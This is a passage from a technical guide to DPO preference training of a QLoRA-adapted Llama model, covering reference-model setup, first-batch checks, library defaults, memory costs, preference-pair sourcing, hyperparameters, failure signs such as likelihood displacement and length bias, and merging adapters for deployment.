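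| SFT adapter loaded twice | 0.08 GB | Exact | Not telling the software which copy is the reference |
| Stored log-probabilities | Almost none | Exact | Reusing them after changing the template or length limit |

For most projects on one GPU, loading the adapter twice is the best choice if the software supports it. Stored log-probabilities are a good alternative when memory is tight or training lasts more than one epoch.

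### One continued adapter or two stacked ones

These arrangements also differ in what the second phase can learn. Loading the SFT adapter twice means continuing to train one of the copies, while merging stacks a new adapter on top of the old one. With B₁A₁ as the SFT adapter's product and B₂A₂ as the new one's, the layer's weights become

continued: W′ = Ŵ + (α/r)BA, a total change of rank r at most

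stacked: W′ = Ŵ + (α/r)B₁A₁ + (α/r)B₂A₂, a total change of rank 2r at most

At rank 16, the total change is limited to rank 16 if DPO continues training the SFT adapter and rank 32 if it stacks a second one. For example, suppose SFT with a rank-1 adapter added 1 to the top-left weight of a 2×2 matrix, and DPO would ideally add 1 to the bottom-right weight as well. Two stacked rank-1 adapters can represent both changes, but a single continued adapter can't, so it would have to give up part of what it learned in SFT.

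The continued adapter, however, can replace the top-left change with the bottom-right one, which is a rank-2 change from the SFT model. A new rank-1 adapter can only remove the first or add the second. In general, a continued rank-r adapter can change the SFT model's weights by up to rank 2r, but its total change from the base model cannot exceed rank r.

Neither limit is likely to matter much at rank 16. A preference label carries at most one bit of information, so 10,000 pairs carry at most 10,000 bits, while the adapters have 42 million parameters. Memory and precision are better reasons to choose between the arrangements. The learning rate may need adjusting because a new adapter starts with B at zero and trains slowly at first, while a continued one has two nonzero matrices from the start.

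One can also stack adapters without merging, by keeping the SFT adapter frozen but active while training a second adapter beside it. The reference is then the base model with only the SFT adapter active. This gives both an exact reference and the higher total rank, but the software must keep both adapters active. Hugging Face's usual command for activating one adapter disables the others, so the new adapter would be applied to the base model without SFT.

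### What a wrong reference does to the loss

Suppose someone continues training the SFT adapter and the software switches it off to compute the reference. Write π₀ for the base model and π_S for the SFT model. For any answer,

log(π/π₀) = log(π/π_S) + log(π_S/π₀)

The first term on the right is the log-ratio that DPO should use. The second term is the change SFT made to the answer's log-probability, and it stays fixed during DPO. Each pair's margin is therefore the correct margin plus a constant equal to β times the difference between SFT's effects on the two answers.

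Take a pair in which SFT raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 40 nats and that of the rejected one by 25. These are ordinary amounts, since 40 nats over 200 tokens is only 0.2 per token. With β = 0.1, the run starts like this:

| First step | SFT model as reference | Base model as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward, chosen | 0 | 4.0 |
| Implicit reward, rejected | 0 | 2.5 |
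| Margin | 0 | 1.5 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.201 |
| Weight of the pair | 0.50 | 0.18 |

With the wrong reference, the pair looks mostly learned before DPO training starts, and its weight is little more than a third of the correct value. If the ideal margin is 2, a correct run widens the gap between the two answers by 20 nats from where SFT left it, while the faulty run reaches the same margin after widening the gap by only 5 nats.

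The error can also go the other way when the rejected answers are the SFT model's own mistakes, as in the dental project, because SFT may have raised their probability more than that of the chosen answers. Swapping the two figures gives a starting margin of −1.5, a loss of 1.70 and a weight of 0.82, and the run has to widen the gap by 35 nats to reach a margin of 2. Some pairs therefore get too little training and others too much, for reasons unrelated to how strongly people prefer one answer over the other.

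The effect can be worse with IPO, which would train the policy to favour the chosen answer in this pair less than the SFT model did. IPO's target gap at β = 0.1 is 5, but the pair already has a gap of 15 when measured from the base model.

### Checking the first batch

In a correct run, the first loss is about 0.693, and the rewards of both the chosen and the rejected answers are close to zero, whatever the value of β. Hugging Face's trainer reports averages over 10 steps by default, and the policy changes a little during those steps. Logging the first step or running an evaluation before training gives a cleaner reading. The logged accuracy may be 0% at the start, because equal rewards don't count as a correct ordering.

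The rewards are a more reliable check than the loss, because errors in different pairs can average out in the loss. If two thirds of the pairs started with a margin of 1.5 and one third with −1.5, the average loss would be 0.70, close to the correct starting value of 0.69. But with the numbers from the example, the average rewards would be 3.5 for chosen answers and 3.0 for rejected ones, when both should be zero.

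Some settings change the expected starting loss. IPO starts at 25 when β = 0.1, the square of its target gap. Label smoothing leaves the starting value at 0.693. AgileRL, another training library, adds an SFT loss on the chosen answers by default, according to its documentation page *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, so the total starts higher. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, can also make two identical models produce different outputs. Hugging Face's trainer turns it off in both models by default.

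The check only compares the policy with the reference, so it misses faults that affect both. If the SFT adapter never loaded and a new adapter was added directly to the base model, the loss is still 0.693. It is also 0.693 if the merged model lost quality when it was quantized back to 4 bits. One can catch these faults by measuring the starting policy's loss on the held-out SFT answers, which should be close to the value at the end of the first phase.

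### What the libraries do by default

Hugging Face's training library, TRL, has changed how it handles the reference model. Its 2024 documentation offered the first three arrangements. To use the third, users loaded the SFT adapter twice, under the names "train" and "reference", and gave both names to the trainer. If they supplied neither a reference model nor a reference adapter name, the trainer used the model with its adapter switched off as the reference. This was the right reference for a new adapter on a merged model, but the wrong one for a continued SFT adapter.

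This mistake was easy to make because leaving out the reference often solved a more pressing problem. In the GitHub discussion *ref_model not needed in Fine_tune_a_Mistral_7b_model_with_DPO.ipynb*, leaving it out fixed one user's memory shortage. In the forum post *Ref_model in DPOTrainer*, a user with an adapter already loaded reported that training froze with an explicit reference and ran without one, then asked whether leaving it out affected anything.

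TRL 0.29 removed the option to name a reference adapter, according to the automatically written summary of *bump trl to 0.29* (hjh0119, 2026), a proposed update to the ms-swift training framework. Code from older TRL tutorials may therefore no longer run. The proposed update keeps the option in ms-swift so that old configurations still work.

Hugging Face's current documentation describes the default reference as "the model state before DPO training starts". To continue training an SFT adapter, one loads it as trainable and passes the model to the trainer without settings for a new adapter. Read literally, that definition makes the SFT model the reference, as it should be. But the documentation doesn't explain how the trainer preserves the starting adapter while training changes it, perhaps by keeping a frozen copy.

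A 2026 copy of Hugging Face's adapter guide instead describes the default reference as the frozen base model. The two descriptions agree for a new adapter, which starts out making no change to the base model, but conflict for one that has already been through SFT. The first-batch check is the practical way to find out which reference an installed version uses, and it is worth repeating after an upgrade.

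PyTorch's *disable_adapter* describes a torchtune function that switches off all the model's adapters, so the base model serves as the DPO reference. With this function, the SFT adapter has to be merged into the base model first. Axolotl, another training tool, also loads no separate reference by default when training adapters, but the code change *feat: enable trl's autounwrap* includes a setting that loads one.

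AgileRL keeps a separate frozen reference adapter by default. When it loads a checkpoint from the previous phase, it copies the trained adapter into the reference adapter. The SFT model therefore becomes the reference for DPO, and the DPO model can become the reference for later reinforcement learning. This is the most convenient design for a pipeline with several phases.

AgileRL doesn't load an adapter whose rank differs from the current setting unless the user allows it to pad the smaller adapter. Padding with zeros doesn't change BA, but the layer multiplies BA by α/r. If the rank goes from 16 to 32 and α stays the same, the SFT adapter has half its former effect, unless the library corrects for this. This would weaken the policy and the reference equally, so the first loss would still look right. Keeping the same rank and α in both phases avoids the problem.

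### Memory and time for each step

A DPO step needs more memory than an SFT step, even when storing the reference takes almost no extra memory. Each pair produces two texts, the prompt with the chosen answer and the prompt with the rejected one. Hugging Face's sample code runs both through the policy together, then runs both through the reference without computing gradients. The reference pass doesn't need to save each layer's input, but it produces a second set of output scores, which the code holds in memory alongside the first.

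With texts of 2,048 tokens and the same assumptions as in the earlier memory budget, Llama 3.1 8B needs:

| Item | SFT, one example | DPO, one pair, frozen reference adapter | DPO, one pair, stored log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen 4-bit model | 5.70 GB | 5.70 GB | 5.70 GB |
| Trained adapter, gradients and optimiser states | 0.50 GB | 0.50 GB | 0.50 GB |
| Reference adapter | – | 0.08 GB | – |
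| Saved layer inputs | 0.54 GB | 1.07 GB | 1.07 GB |
| Policy's output scores | 1.05 GB | 2.10 GB | 2.10 GB |
| Reference's output scores | – | 2.10 GB | – |
| Total | 7.79 GB | 11.55 GB | 9.37 GB |

All three totals fit on a 16 GB card, even with a few gigabytes added for overhead. A second full copy of the model would bring the total to 17.2 GB, too much for the card. Because the output scores take up so much memory, software that avoids storing them all can save more than a smaller adapter would.

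The default batch size can also require too much memory. Hugging Face's trainer processes 8 pairs at a time, with a limit of 1,024 tokens per text. If all 16 texts reached the limit, this model would need about 27 GB. Processing one pair at a time and adding up the gradients, as in SFT, avoids this.

A DPO pair takes about 2.7 times as much computation as an SFT example if all the texts are the same length. With frozen weights and recomputed activations, training on one text takes about as much computation as three forward passes: the original pass, the recomputation, and the backward pass through the frozen layers. A pair contains two texts, so training on it takes six passes, and the reference adds two more, for a total of eight. Storing the reference log-probabilities saves no computation over a single epoch, since the software still has to calculate them once. Over two epochs, it reduces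 the total from 16 passes per pair to 14.

### When to choose a different reference

Repeated rounds of DPO, each with new pairs, raise the question again. The reference can be the original SFT model or the result of the previous round, and the choice changes how far the model can drift. If each round reached the exact optimum for the same reward r, and each used the previous round's model as its reference, then after k rounds the policy would be

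π_k(y | x) ∝ π_S(y | x) · exp(k · r(x, y)/β)

This is the optimum for a single round with β/k, so three rounds at β = 0.1 are equivalent to one round at about 0.033. Keeping the SFT model as the reference in every round preserves the original penalty. Updating the reference lets the model improve further but risks drift, which a higher β can offset.

A related method, TR-DPO, updates the reference during training. By default, Hugging Face's implementation replaces the reference every 512 steps with a mix of 60% current policy and 40% old reference. This implementation doesn't work with adapters unless there is a separate reference model, so it suits few QLoRA runs. One pass over 10,000 pairs with a batch size of 16 also takes only 625 steps, enough for one update.

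Another option is to use a stronger model as the reference. Liu, Liu and Cohan's *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* notes that the reference can limit DPO's effectiveness, and reports that results are sensitive to the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose a stronger model favours the chosen answer by 30 nats and the policy by only 10. At β = 0.1 the margin starts at −2 and the weight at 0.88, so training updates the policy strongly until it separates the answers about as well as the stronger model does. Storing the log-probabilities makes this practical, because the large model has to process each pair only once. In practice the two models need the same tokeniser, and the 0.693 check no longer applies.

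Some preference methods, such as SimPO, use no reference model. One motive is that DPO can stop correcting the policy too early on pairs where the reference prefers the rejected answer, a problem that *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* addresses. Dropping the reference saves the extra forward passes, but it also removes the term that ties the policy to the SFT model. SimPO did worse than plain DPO in Li's comparison.

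## Running the second phase: pairs, settings and signs of failure

With the correct reference model, the result of the second phase depends mostly on the preference pairs. Bad pairs can make the model worse even while the loss falls as expected, so evaluating a run requires checking several logged metrics together and reading the model's outputs.

### Where the pairs come from

Each pair needs two answers to the same prompt and a judgment of which is better. Human raters are the most direct and most expensive source of judgments, and they often disagree, as they did in Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation test.

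An AI judge is much cheaper than human judges. For open-ended requests, Lanchantin and colleagues scored the model's answers to each prompt with an 8-billion-parameter reward model, then paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. The mathematics problems had known answers, so instead of a judge they used a program that checked each solution and recognised 2/4 and 0.5 as the same number. They then paired a random correct solution with a random incorrect one.

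A problem produces this kind of pair only if the model sometimes solves it and sometimes fails. Lanchantin and colleagues had to skip roughly half of their problems for this reason. If the model solves a problem 90% of the time, four samples have a 34% chance of including both a correct and an incorrect solution, and eight samples have a 57% chance. At a 50% success rate, four samples have an 88% chance.

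Many public datasets pair answers from two different sources. *DCRM* (2025) describes some in which the chosen answer always comes from the stronger of two models. Olmo 3 was trained successfully on such pairs. However, DPO may also teach differences between the two models that are unrelated to quality, such as a frequent opening phrase, because these also distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones.

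### The model's own answers and borrowed ones

Answers sampled from the SFT model usually make better pairs than answers from elsewhere, because they contain the mistakes the model really makes.

*CroCo* (2026) tested this on EuroLLM-9B. DPO on the model's own answers won in 10 of 14 settings. With answers from a smaller model, aya-3B, and everything else unchanged, the gains were at most 1.7 points and often zero or slightly negative. The weaker source might explain part of the difference, but the same procedure won in 11 of 14 settings when aya-3B trained on its own answers.

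There are exceptions. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models on borrowed pairs and on pairs of their own answers, with the same reward model labelling both. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which an AI judge compares answers to open-ended requests:

| Starting model | Before DPO | After borrowed pairs | After own pairs |
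|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B (SFT only) | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Only the strongest model gained more from its own answers. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model first needs varied examples of good and bad answers, and benefits from its own answers once they are good enough. A second round of training supports this. After a first round on borrowed pairs, Zephyr reached 33.3% with its own answers and 23.8% with more borrowed ones. *InCo-DPO* (2025) reports that a Mistral base model learned more from the answers of a much stronger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, than from its own, while two instruction-tuned models did worse with borrowed answers.

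*SIMPLEMIX* (2025) argues that a model's own answers help mainly on tasks with a right answer, such as mathematics, and make little difference on open-ended ones. The Llama result is hard to reconcile with this, since AlpacaEval is mostly open-ended.

Someone who starts from an instruction-tuned model should therefore sample pairs from the SFT model. After a short SFT phase on a pretrained model, a first round on good pairs from an existing dataset may work better. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a compromise that mixes existing pairs with one batch of the model's own answers, generated before training.

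### Renewing the pairs during training

Even the model's own answers go out of date as training changes it. Meta dealt with this in 2024 by training Llama 3 in six rounds of SFT and DPO. In each round, DPO mainly used the newest human comparisons of answers from the best models of earlier rounds.

Online DPO generates new pairs throughout training. In *Ministral 3*, the current policy generates two answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.7, and a reward model estimates the probability p that the first is better. The loss has the same form as label smoothing, but uses each pair's own p instead of a fixed 1 − ε. With p = 0.7, the loss is lowest when the first answer's margin over the second is 0.85, so an uncertain judgment produces only a small preference. An answer that gets stuck in an endless loop loses automatically. Offline pairs can miss this fault if nobody sampled a looping answer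 before training.

The Mistral report states that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than SFT or offline DPO, but gives no figures. Lanchantin and colleagues measured a large advantage for online DPO over offline DPO. Their offline pairs were also the model's own answers, but sampled only once before training, so the advantage came from renewing the pairs.

Smaller models may benefit less from online DPO. When Mistral applied it to its reasoning models, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models improved substantially on chat benchmarks, but the 3-billion-parameter model did not improve significantly. Two or three rounds of sampling and training on one GPU can substitute for online DPO and use less compute. Sampling four 300-token answers to each of 5,000 prompts generates 6 million tokens per round.

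### Learning rate, β, epochs and length

These are reasonable settings for a first run with a rank-16 adapter:

| Setting | First try | When to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Raise it if the margin stays near zero |
| β | 0.1 | Raise it if the model drifts too far from the SFT model |
| Epochs | 1 | Add new pairs before adding a second epoch |
| Batch size | 32 pairs | Larger batches give steadier but fewer updates |
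| Maximum length | Long enough for nearly every pair | Drop the few pairs that don't fit |

Hugging Face recommends a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ for DPO with LoRA in its guide to adapters and about 10⁻⁵ in the documentation for its DPO trainer. The corresponding rates for full fine-tuning are 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. The trainer's default is 10⁻⁶, so anyone training adapters has to raise it.

These rates are 20 to 40 times lower than the 2 × 10⁻⁴ that Hugging Face suggests for SFT with LoRA. One likely reason is that SFT trains the model to make example text more likely, while DPO also trains it to make rejected answers less likely, with no limit on how unlikely they can become. Large updates against a rejected answer can also damage the model's ability to produce similar text.

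In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) found that a rank-32 adapter trained at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ behaved almost exactly like full fine-tuning at 5 × 10⁻⁷ on a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters. At 2 × 10⁻⁵, the adapter picked up even more of a bias that the researchers had planted in the labels. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) chose a higher rate, 10⁻⁴, for rank-16 adapters after testing a range on 500 held-out examples. Its adapters covered only the attention matrices, and it tried no rate below 5 × 10⁻⁵, so it doesn't show that 5 × 10⁻⁶ would have been worse. Because the published rates differ so much, it makes sense to try 5 × 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁵ and compare the answers.

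The trainer's default of three epochs is too many for most small datasets. By default, the trainer also limits the prompt and answer together to 1,024 tokens and cuts any excess from the end. A 900-token prompt leaves 124 tokens for each answer, so a pair whose answers differ only after that point has no effect. Answers longer than 124 tokens also lose their end marker.

### Reading the logs together

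Hugging Face's trainer logs the average implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers, the average margin between them, and the accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher reward. It also logs the average log-probability of each kind of answer under the policy. It evaluates held-out pairs only if the user turns this on, which is worth doing because a model can memorise its training pairs.

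Dividing a reward by β gives the change in log-probability since the start of training. At β = 0.1, a chosen reward of −0.8 means that the chosen answers have lost 8 nats on average, which makes a typical one about 3,000 times less likely. Here are some invented but typical readings on held-out pairs at β = 0.1:

| Chosen reward | Rejected reward | Margin | Accuracy | Probable meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
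| 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.03 | 58% | The policy has hardly changed |
| 0.3 | −0.9 | 1.2 | 75% | Training is going well |
| −0.8 | −2.0 | 1.2 | 75% | Chosen answers are losing probability |
| −9 | −21 | 12 | 76% | The policy has moved very far from the reference |

The second and third rows have the same margin and accuracy, so they can be told apart only by their separate rewards. In the last row, the margin is ten times larger but the accuracy is hardly better, so most of the movement in the rewards was wasted.

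The raw log-probabilities are harder to interpret than the rewards because a batch of long answers has a lower total than a batch of short ones, regardless of training. The rewards avoid most of this noise by subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities for the same answers.

### Likelihood displacement

In likelihood displacement, the chosen answers lose probability even though their margin over the rejected answers grows. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found this on held-out test data as well as on the training pairs.

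Displacement is harmless if the probability goes to other good answers. Razin, Malladi and colleagues showed in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) that it can also go to answers with the opposite meaning. They trained small models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

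This happens because of how a model scores tokens. Each token has a vector, and its score is the inner product of that vector with a hidden vector that summarises the text so far. A DPO update moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's.

Suppose the vectors have only one dimension, which measures how negative a word is, with "No" at 2, "Never" at 3 and "Yes" at −2. The update direction is 2 − 3 = −1. Moving the hidden vector by this amount changes the three scores as follows:

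| Word | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | −2 | 85% | 23% |
| Never (rejected) | −3 | 10% | 1% |
| Yes | +2 | 5% | 75% |

The update made "No" 23 times as likely as "Never", up from 8.5 times, as the loss is designed to do. But "Never" differed from "No" only in being more negative, so the update also made the model less negative in general.

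Longer answers work in a similar way. Razin and colleagues derived a measure of how similar two answers look to the model, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If H_w is the sum of the model's hidden vectors over the tokens of the chosen answer and H_l is the same sum for the rejected answer, then

CHES = H_w · H_l − H_w · H_w

With H_w = (2, 1), a rejected answer with H_l = (3, 1) gives a score of 7 − 5 = 2, and one with H_l = (−1, 2) gives 0 − 5 = −5, so the first pair is more dangerous. Computing the scores takes one forward pass over the dataset.

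The researchers tested the measure by training models on sets of 512 pairs with different CHES scores. The chosen answers lost more probability in sets with higher scores and gained probability in the sets with the lowest scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the effect.

### The refusal experiment and its remedies

In a more realistic experiment, Razin and colleagues tried to make two instruction-tuned models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and an AI judge marked them as refusals or not. A refusal beat a non-refusal, and a reward model decided between two answers of the same kind. Training had the opposite of the intended effect:

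| Model | Refusals before DPO | Refusals after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These figures are for the training prompts, and the drops on test prompts were similar. The models already refused most requests, so in more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. As with "No" and "Never", making one refusal less likely made refusals in general less likely. The refusal rate also fell when the models were trained only on pairs of two refusals or only on pairs of two non-refusals.

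Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores solved the problem and raised refusal rates. The researchers normalised the scores for answer length, because the plain score tends to be higher when the rejected answer is longer, so filtering by it would favour long chosen answers. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept.

Discarding 85% or more of a small dataset leaves little to train on, and it is often unnecessary. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has improved general instruction-following in many projects, which suggests that displacement is often harmless there. Displacement is most dangerous when the training is meant to protect one specific behaviour and most pairs don't test it. In that case, a simpler filter is to keep only pairs in which one answer shows the behaviour and the other does not. The score mostly selects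 these pairs anyway.

The experiment also qualifies the advice to use the model's own answers, because two samples from one model are often nearly the same. Sampling four or eight answers and pairing two that clearly differ keeps the advantage of using the model's own answers and avoids near-identical pairs, which are the most dangerous.

Another remedy is to add the SFT loss on the chosen answers:

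L = L_DPO + λ · L_SFT

This pulls the chosen answers' probability back up. Meta used it for Llama 3 with λ = 0.2. In the refusal experiment, it prevented the drop but raised the refusal rates less than filtering did. It also rewards copying the chosen answer's exact wording, including any mistakes, and adds another setting to tune.

The strength of this term depends on whether the software averages or sums the SFT loss over tokens. For a 200-token answer at β = 0.1, DPO starts by pushing up the answer's total log-probability with a force of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. An averaged SFT loss adds λ/200, or 0.005 at λ = 1. The SFT term matters more later because DPO's force shrinks as the margin grows, and the two forces are equal when the margin reaches about 2.9. A summed SFT loss adds a force of 1 at λ = 1, twenty times DPO's starting force, so the run is mostly SFT.

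Researchers still disagree about what causes displacement. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes it to implicit rewards that are not properly normalised, and finds that the damage is concentrated in a few outlier tokens.

### When the reference prefers the rejected answer

DPO can also stop correcting a pair too early. If the reference favours the rejected answer by 30 nats and training narrows that gap to 10, the pair's weight at β = 0.1 drops to 0.12, though the model still strongly prefers the rejected answer. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, an ICLR 2026 paper, calls this premature satisfaction.

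The paper proposes a one-line change named HyPO. Write Δ for the chosen answer's log-probability minus the rejected one's, under the policy or the reference. The two margins are

DPO: m = β(Δ_policy − Δ_ref)

HyPO: m = β(Δ_policy − max(0, Δ_ref))

HyPO matches DPO when the reference model gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. When the rejected answer has the higher probability, HyPO treats the reference as neutral. In the example, the HyPO margin is 0.1 × (−10 − 0) = −1 and the weight is 0.73, so the pair keeps its influence on training.

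On a Llama-3-8B model with otherwise identical training, HyPO made the chosen answer more likely than the rejected one in 60.4% of held-out pairs, up from 55.9% with DPO. Its answers also beat DPO's in 55.9% of direct comparisons. The paper's headline figure, a 41.2% average relative improvement over DPO, also reflects two other changes, a stronger reference model and a fixed extra margin. In tests on two Llama 3 models, the complete method's average win rate was 8.9 points above DPO's, and the one-line change accounted for 4.7 of those points.

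The gain is real, but the diagnosis is partly an effect of length. An answer of 300 tokens at −0.5 nats per token has a log-probability of −150, while one of 100 tokens has −50. If the longer answer is the chosen one, the reference scores it 100 nats lower, although both answers have the same average per token. HyPO would give such a pair almost its full weight for a very long time. As the paper acknowledges, HyPO can also amplify labelling mistakes, because the "rejected" answer is sometimes the better one and the reference ranks it correctly. Hugging Face's trainer doesn't list HyPO among its losses, so using it requires custom code. Checking the labels of pairs where the reference favours the rejected answer is a better first step.

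### Length bias

People and AI judges tend to prefer longer answers, and DPO exaggerates this preference. When Ferrara and colleagues used DPO to train a 0.5-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 comparisons by human raters, its average answer grew from 295 to 385 tokens.

The held-out accuracy showed that much of what the model had learned was about answer length. Accuracy was 64.0% on pairs where one answer was at least 1.5 times as long as the other, but only 52.1% on pairs of similar length, barely better than guessing. Anyone can run this check by splitting their held-out pairs the same way. A steady rise in the length of sampled answers is another sign that the model is learning to favor length.

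Ferrara and colleagues' remedy is to add a trainable number θ to the margin when the chosen answer is longer, and subtract it when the rejected answer is longer. θ settled at about 0.8, which gives a new pair a weight of 0.31 instead of 0.50 if the chosen answer is longer, and 0.69 if it is shorter. This removed about half of the extra length, and a reward model scored the answers almost as highly as DPO's.

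Penalising length directly is riskier. A published penalty, at its recommended strength, shortened the answers to 138 tokens and made them worse than the model's answers before DPO. In a related test, it also increased Markdown formatting, apparently because training shifted from exploiting one superficial feature to exploiting another.

Before trying a special loss, one can balance the data so that the longer answer is chosen about as often as the shorter one. Hugging Face's trainer also has a version of the loss that divides by the number of tokens. None of these methods can determine how long answers should be. Ferrara and colleagues prove that one cannot tell from the labels alone whether longer answers are really better or all raters share a bias toward them.

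### Wrong labels

A pair with reversed labels has more influence on the gradient as the policy learns to prefer good answers. Once the policy separates good answers from bad ones by a margin of 2, a correctly labelled pair has a gradient weight of 0.12, while a reversed pair has a weight of 0.88.

Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong, and the policy can't tell which. The two groups pull equally hard when

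0.8 · σ(−m) = 0.2 · σ(m)

which gives a margin of 1.39. In a single epoch, random errors therefore act as a brake, and DPO still learns the right direction. Over several epochs, the model can memorise the wrong labels one by one. The sign is a training accuracy that rises well above the held-out accuracy. With 20% of the labels wrong, even a perfect model would score only 80%, so a training accuracy of 95% has to include memorised errors.

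The most useful remedy is to read the pairs with the most negative margins after one epoch, since many of them will be mistakes. Dropping pairs that raters disagree about also helps, as does using an AI judge to compare each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped. If errors remain, the "robust" loss can be used, typically with a setting of 0.1. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) deliberately reversed 20% of its labels and lost less performance than competing methods by penalising only the tokens it rated as high-risk.

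### Overtraining

An overtrained model has very large margins, near-perfect training accuracy and sharply negative rewards for both chosen and rejected answers. Its samples may repeat themselves, ramble or all start the same way. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries for four epochs. The paper's more conservative loss beat DPO by a statistically significant amount from the second epoch on, which suggests DPO was already overtraining by then.

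The held-out DPO loss is an unreliable basis for deciding when to stop training. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) found that checkpoints with a higher held-out loss often had better win rates, so stopping at the lowest loss meant choosing a worse model. The average loss can rise because the model confidently ranks a few pairs wrongly, even while most of its answers are still improving.

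Saving the adapter several times per epoch and comparing the checkpoints' answers takes longer but works better. Each checkpoint answers the same held-out prompts as the SFT model, and a person or an AI judge picks the better answer without knowing which model wrote it. With 200 prompts, the standard error of the win rate is about 3.5 percentage points, so a 60% win rate is a clear improvement, but 53% could be chance. If all the checkpoints look overtrained, the next thing to try is a lower learning rate or a higher β.

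### Whether low-rank adapters soften these failures

There is little direct evidence on whether an adapter protects against drift, and that evidence gives no reason to rely on it for protection, although one might expect some because an adapter can make only limited changes to the model.

In the closest comparison, Ferrara and colleagues planted a bias by having simulated raters favour answers signed with a woman's name. DPO raised the probability of such a signature from 0.50 to 0.96 with full fine-tuning and to 0.95 with a rank-32 adapter, and the policy moved equally far from the reference in both cases. This was a single run on a very small model. Likelihood displacement also occurs with adapters. The Reddit experiment used LoRA, and its chosen answers still lost probability.

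Rank also seems to make little difference. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) ran DPO on four models with ranks 16 and 64 and got roughly the same results, but did not compare them with full fine-tuning because of memory limits.

Some evidence from SFT suggests the opposite. He et al. cite one study in which LoRA changed the model's token probabilities less than full fine-tuning did, and another that found LoRA more sensitive to the learning rate. It is unclear whether the first result applies to DPO, and none of this work isolates the effect of a 4-bit base model. Until someone tests that effect, a QLoRA run needs the same checks as any other DPO run.

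## Merging the adapters and preparing the model for use

After DPO, the model consists of a frozen 4-bit base and an adapter file of about 84 MB. It can run in that form, or one can merge the adapters into the base weights to get a model that needs no adapter support. Merging takes a line or two of code, but different methods give slightly different models, and rounding the merged weights back to 4 bits can erase most of what training changed.

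### The options for an 8-billion-parameter model

Merging computes Ŵ + (α/r)BA once for each matrix and stores the result. For Llama 3.1 8B with a rank-16 adapter, the choices are:

| Form | Memory for weights | Speed | Closeness to the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| NF4 base with separate adapters | 5.8 GB | Slowest, because each layer unpacks codes and runs the adapter | Closest |
| Adapters merged into the expanded NF4 weights | 16.1 GB | No unpacking and no adapter, but more data to read | Very close, apart from 16-bit rounding |
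| Adapters merged into the original 16-bit weights | 16.1 GB | The same | A different base from the one in training |
| Merged, then rounded to 4 bits again | 5 to 6 GB | Depends on the format and the GPU | Least predictable |

Separate adapters also let several tasks share one base model. Four adapters on one NF4 model take up about 6 GB, while four merged 16-bit models take up 64 GB. However, keeping an adapter separate makes the model slower. In a single measurement with another 4-bit format, *Scale-QLoRA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a separate adapter added 5.6% to the time for processing a prompt and 24% to the time for generating text.

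Even this option can go wrong if the serving software handles adapters differently from the training software. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* reports that one serving set-up applied an adapter at 0.4 to 0.5 times its proper strength because it rounded the base layer's output to 16 bits before adding the adapter's much smaller contribution. With another adapter, the serving program skipped 80 of the 232 matrices and gave no error.

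A merged 16-bit model avoids these problems but needs almost three times as much memory, so many people compress it again. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* shows how to save a model trained with Unsloth in 16 bits, or as a GGUF file (the format llama.cpp uses) with roughly 4, 8 or 16 bits per weight.

### Merging into the expanded or the original weights

The adapters learned to work with the rounded base. If W is an original weight matrix and Ŵ is its NF4 version, the two possible merges are

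trained model: Ŵ + (α/r)BA

original base: W + (α/r)BA

Merging the adapters into the original weights gives a model that differs from the trained one by W − Ŵ, the rounding error, which can be larger than the update itself. In the earlier NF4 example, a weight of 0.016 became 0.0129 after quantization and dequantization. If the adapters add 0.002, that weight is 0.0149 in the trained model but 0.018 after a merge into the original weights.

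It isn't obvious which model will be better. The original weights are more accurate, but part of the adapters' update may compensate for rounding errors that are no longer there. Kanda and Hatano (2025), in *量子化 bit 幅の異なる基盤モデルに対する Adapter の転移性を活用した Low-Rank Adaptation*, a Japanese conference paper that they also presented in English as *Post-LoRA Restoration*, measured the effect. They trained rank-16 attention adapters on Llama 3 models that they had rounded to 4 bits, then moved the same adapters to the 16-bit originals. These are the percentages of correct answers:

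| Task | Model size | 4-bit base, as trained | Original 16-bit base | Trained and run in 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 1B | 17.4 | 16.6 | 21.6 |
| | 3B | 39.8 | 37.9 | 42.9 |
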